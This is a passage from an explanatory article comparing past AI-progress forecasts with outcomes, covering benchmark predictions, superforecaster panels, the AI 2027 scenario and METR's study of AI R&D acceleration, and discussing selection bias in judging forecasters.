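The forecasters' largest error was in mathematics. They had expected a score of about 50% on the MATH benchmark in 2025, but Google's Minerva model reached it three years early. Steinhardt had thought that forecast surprisingly high. Progress on altered images was slower than the forecasters expected.

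The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022. It asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) to estimate when AI would reach certain levels in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On four such questions, the experts had given an average probability of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

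*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, instead overestimated the pace of progress. In the scenario, AI systems take over more and more AI research and speed it up. It predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75%. In early 2026, the project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event two years into the scenario would happen after about three years and one month. But most of the scenario's acceleration comes after its first year, so the 2025 results barely test that part of the forecast.

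In its 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that the pace of growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, so that three years of earlier progress would fit into one. Their estimates ranged from 8% to 20%. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it would grow 1,000-fold a year at triple the pace.

That forecast has not yet been confirmed or refuted. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes a tripling look more plausible than it did in 2025. But the finding covers only one company and is based on an index of test scores, while the forecast is about effective compute. A company could also double its pace and stay there without reaching triple.

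### Which way the errors ran

Since 2020, most forecasters have underestimated progress in language models. The 2020 post, Cotra's biological anchors, Steinhardt's forecasters and the 2022 panels all predicted slower progress in inputs or scores than occurred. These errors don't show that growth accelerated, because a steady rate that was higher than expected would also produce them.

Forecasts that assumed a rising growth rate have mostly been too fast so far. Kurzweil's curve for computing power per dollar overshot, and so did the first year of *AI 2027*. "AI and Compute" didn't assume a rising rate, but people who extended its trend mistook an unusually fast period for a normal one.

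This pattern might partly reflect which forecasts were chosen. People remember forecasts that came true or failed spectacularly, so a survey of famous ones is weak evidence of how well forecasters usually do. A longer record also includes forecasts that were much too early, such as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Selection can also make obscure forecasts look better than they are. In a comment under the 2020 post, a reader mentions that several methods he tried in 2018 pointed to almost human-level AI around 2026. Nobody knows how many other readers had methods that pointed to other years, so it is hard to judge how impressive his result is.

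Steinhardt's forecasts and the 2022 panels suffer less from this bias, because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers and published the wrong forecasts along with the right ones. They are the best evidence that people underestimated progress on language and mathematics benchmarks between 2021 and 2025. But the results aren't independent, because the same few advances in language models raised most of the scores. They also depend on the choice of benchmark, since developers worked hard on mathematics and exam questions and much less on making models resist altered images, where the forecasters had been too optimistic.
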